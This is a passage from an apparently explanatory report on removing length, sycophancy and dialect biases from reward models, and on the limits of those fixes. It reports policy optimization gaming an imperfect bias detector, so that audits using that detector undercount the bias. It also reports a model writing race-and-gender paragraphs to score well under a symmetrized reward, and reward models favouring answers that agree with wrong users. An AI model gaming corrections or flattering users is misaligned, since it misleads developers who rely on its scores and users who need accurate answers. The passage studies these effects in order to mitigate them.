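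The method worked well for length. An older reward model chose a correct answer over a wrong one 84% of the time when the correct answer was long, but 50% when it was short. After the edit, the figures were 47% and 46%. Some newer reward models had the opposite bias, probably because their developers had overcorrected for length. One chose the correct answer 81% of the time when it was short and 56% when it was long. The edit changed these figures to 82% and 76%.

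Fein and colleagues also tested the length correction under real optimization pressure, using best-of-64. On math problems, the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007 in absolute value. The accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The edit also greatly reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty and partly reduced a preference for options in certain positions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the general benchmark, fell by less than one percentage point.

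Sycophancy was harder to remove, because agreement with users who are right and agreement with users who are wrong appear to lie along much the same direction. On math questions, the edit raised one reward model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 76% to 89% and lowered its acceptance of right ones from 96% to 28%. Fein and colleagues also found a weak preference for the writing styles of particular language models, which they consider too complex for this method to remove.

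They didn't test any demographic bias, but they expect fairness problems to be hard to correct with the edit, as sycophancy is. Dialect bias may be easier to correct than they expect, because dialects have consistent grammatical markers and matched translations could supply the contrasting examples. A bias about which advice suits which user would probably be harder, because it depends on the content of both the prompt and the answer.

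### When the group matters to a good answer

One objection to all these methods is that equal treatment can make answers worse. A request for notable female filmmakers needs different names from a request for male ones, and some medical risks differ by sex. Some users who write in African American Language may want replies in it. A rule that fixed each dialect's share at the base policy's level would stop a model from learning to reply in that dialect when users want it.

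Demir and colleagues addressed this by sorting their 2,582 prompt pairs into three classes. In 1,737 pairs the group shouldn't affect the answer, in 379 it should, and in 466 either approach is reasonable. They then trained models on a mixture of prompts but applied the correction only to the first class.

Where demographic group mattered, ordinary training lowered the ratings of written answers, while two of the modified methods kept them near their starting level. The models still used demographic information when it was relevant. However, models trained with the transformed method answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently. In this mixed training, the corrections also did not reduce the final level of bias in yes-or-no decisions.

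Restricting the correction to suitable prompts therefore partly answers the objection, but someone has to decide which prompts are suitable. Demir and colleagues had a language model label the pairs under a policy written with domain experts, and they acknowledge that people could reasonably disagree with the labels. Choi and colleagues leave a similar decision to the developer, who must choose which attributes may affect an answer.

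### When the correction becomes a new target

Another objection is that optimization will exploit the correction just as it exploits the reward model. Shapira and colleagues give this warning about their own penalty, which depends on a detector that will make mistakes, especially on responses unlike its training data.

Suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of mainstream answers, wrongly flags 10% of answers in African American Language as mainstream, and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the scores. The table shows the effect of the 0.2-point penalty when d = 0.2, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the base policy writes half its answers in each dialect (derived).

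| KL coefficient β | Mainstream share, no penalty | Mainstream share, imperfect detector | Mainstream answers that the detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.22 | 71% | 55% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 64% | 45% |

Optimization favors the mainstream answers that escape the penalty, so the detector becomes less accurate as optimization pressure rises. An audit using the same detector would therefore understate the share of mainstream answers. A second detector that makes different mistakes, or readers who know the dialect, could reveal the undercount.

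The penalty still removes most of the amplification at both levels of pressure. A larger penalty would remove more, but no penalty based on this detector can lower the log odds by more than log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, while the bias raises them by δ/β, which has no upper limit. In principle, this detector could keep the shares equal up to about 60 nats at d = 0.2, well beyond typical training, but only up to about 7 nats at d = 0.6 (both derived).

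A model can also satisfy a correction in an unwanted way without fooling a detector. Demir and colleagues suspect that reward symmetrization led the model to write paragraphs about race and gender because they scored well under both prompts. Fein and colleagues warn that removing one bias can redirect optimization toward a related one. For example, if a developer removed a penalty on the grammar of African American Language, the reward model might still score its vocabulary lower, and answers with mainstream vocabulary would keep becoming more common.
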